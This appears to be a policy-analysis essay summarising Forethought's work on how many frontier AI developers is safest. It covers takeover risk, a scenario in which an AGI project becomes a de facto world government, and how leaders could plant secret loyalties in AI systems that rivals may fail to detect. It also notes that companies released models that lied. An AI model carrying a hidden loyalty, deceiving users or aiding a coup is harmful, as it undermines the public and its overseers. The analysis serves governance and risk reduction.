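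Readers of Forethought's note disagreed about whether fewer projects would make takeover less likely. One argued that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one doesn't help much, and every extra project adds danger. A defender of the note replied that one good project could make the others safer by sharing a solution to alignment, showing by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or proving that careful development can be profitable.

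The critic gave these achievements a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk if they happened, but doubted that a company would give a valuable solution to its competitors. The defender expected the good projects to matter more for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. Both later became less hopeful that customers would insist on aligned AI, after companies released models that lied and people used them anyway. The defender still guessed that two projects were better than one, but also better than six. If that guess is right, rising costs would make the world safer if they reduced the number of developers from six to two, and more dangerous if they then reduced it to one.

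Another reader thought the effect on speed mattered most, because centralising would slow AI down a lot. The reader gave the example of nuclear fusion, where many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s until most of the funding went to one type of large reactor, the tokamak, and progress became very slow. Others replied that fusion may have had to wait for better magnets and materials anyway. A slow project is attractive to anyone mainly worried about AI takeover, since it gives safety researchers more time.

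### When an AI project becomes a government

*AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which the first project to build AGI knows how to align it. Someone has to decide whose instructions the AI ultimately follows, and the obvious choice is the project's board. If the AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it, and other people would regain power only if the project chose to give it back.

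This scenario depends on AI progress being very fast, lasting a long time and happening mostly inside one project. Forethought calls the work unfinished and says only that current evidence can't rule out the scenario. Other countries might also intervene in time by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips until the project gave them a copy of the weights.

Forethought concludes that, to the extent people take the scenario seriously, they should prefer a project led by several democratic governments. A company is less likely than a government to end up ruling, but if one did, its chief executive could become a dictator. Forethought also expects the government to take over a private project, in haste and without allies. With several governments in charge, the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

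The arrangement would be temporary, like the founding agreement of the satellite organisation Intelsat, so that the members could design something better later. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed to prevent any country from winning control by rapidly creating digital citizens.

Most of the world would have no vote. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people is the big improvement, and that including all 8 billion adds much less. People in the excluded countries may not be persuaded, and Forethought accepts that their governments might steal the model weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project. It recommends giving these countries large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Such promises would be hard to believe, because a project that could disarm every other country could also break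 its word.

### Five developers, three, two and one

Losing a few developers to rising costs is a much smaller change than any of this. Suppose the leaders of each developer have a 2 per cent chance of giving their AI a secret loyalty, and each rival has an independent 50 per cent chance of discovering it. The table shows how the danger changes with the number of developers.

| Developers | Chance that a given secret loyalty escapes every rival | Chance that at least one exists and stays secret | Share of frontier developers' systems that one would control |
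|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 0.6% | a fifth |
| 3 | 25% | 1.5% | a third |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0% | half |
| 1 | 100% | 2.0% | all |

Going from five developers to three more than doubles the chance that a secret loyalty survives. But it would affect only one of three comparable systems, and the government could use the other two to resist. Going from two developers to one leaves the chance unchanged, because having one fewer group of possible plotters offsets having no other developer to catch them. But the government would then have no comparable system to use against a disloyal one.

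These numbers are invented, and 50 per cent is probably too high, since rivals can't examine weights that they don't have. If each rival has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a secret loyalty, the chance that one survives is between 2.0 and 2.9 per cent for any number of developers from one to five. The number of developers then matters mainly because it affects how much a disloyal system would control.

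*AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This is a reason to prefer three developers to two. An army with one supplier has nothing to compare its system's advice with. With two, it can see that the systems disagree but can't tell which one is disloyal. With three, if only one is disloyal, the army can follow the advice the other two agree on.

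One developer under strong public control might still be safer than two companies that nobody oversees. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to pre-training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The project would hold less power, and many outsiders would have AI nearly as good as its own. But if the same president appointed the project's head, its inspectors and the judges who heard complaints against it, these checks could all fail together. A project controlled by several governments would be harder for one person to capture.

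### Whether cost alone could leave one developer

Rising cost alone is unlikely to leave only one project. Forethought argues that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second project has a reason to enter, because half the revenue would still cover its costs. Suppose AGI brings in $500 billion and costs $200 billion to develop. If two companies split the revenue equally, each would get $250 billion and make a profit. With three companies, each would get about $167 billion and lose money.

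Competition also lowers prices, so the market has to be a little larger than this suggests. In the Cournot model, a second company can cover its fixed cost when a monopolist would earn at least 2.25 times that cost. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a monopoly. A single developer is more likely to result from a government's decision, or from AI research that speeds up in only one company.

Forethought suggests several ways to stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, including outside oversight and cheap access to models near its best. It also suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the recent pace of progress, this would limit the lead to around ten months. But it would also give more groups capable weights, which would increase the dangers that arise once models reach a fixed level of ability.

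### Who gains power over the developers

As costs rise, developers depend more on the companies that provide their chips, buildings and money. This can be a useful check on developers that rent data centres. A developer that runs its models in a rented data centre can't keep a coup going if the owner cuts the power, as SpaceX could do to Anthropic at Colossus 1. Rising costs add much less of a check on the richest developers, such as Google, which owns data centres and designs its own chips.

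The companies that own AI compute could become dangerous themselves. A few cloud companies hold most of the world's supply, and Google both competes with Anthropic and supplies it with chips. A company in that position could favour its own models when compute is scarce, or hold back a competitor that might otherwise have limited its power.

Chip makers' power takes effect more slowly, because a developer that TSMC stopped supplying would keep the chips it already had. When compute is growing fivefold a year, a company that gets no new chips for a year ends up with a fifth of what it needs to keep pace. An embargo could therefore decide a long race, but it would do almost nothing to stop a coup that lasted a week. For the same reason, countries that might withhold chip-making parts from a project that threatened to rule them would have to act early.

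Lenders have the least direct control. If Anthropic stops paying for its TPU systems, the investors can sell the chips, but owning the chips doesn't let them decide how Anthropic trains its models. Lenders have the most influence when a developer needs to borrow again, and may use it to demand more revenue instead of more restraint.

Rising costs increase governments' power over all of these companies, because a developer that needs gigawatts of electricity also needs permits. A government can control the developers without merging them. One reader of Forethought's note expects the American government to take control of AGI projects before they transform society, but to leave them separate. It could use emergency powers or pass new laws, or an official could simply ask a company to keep the government informed of important decisions. Five companies could then go on competing for customers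 while all taking orders from the same president. They would be a much weaker check on that president, even though rising costs had not forced any of them out.
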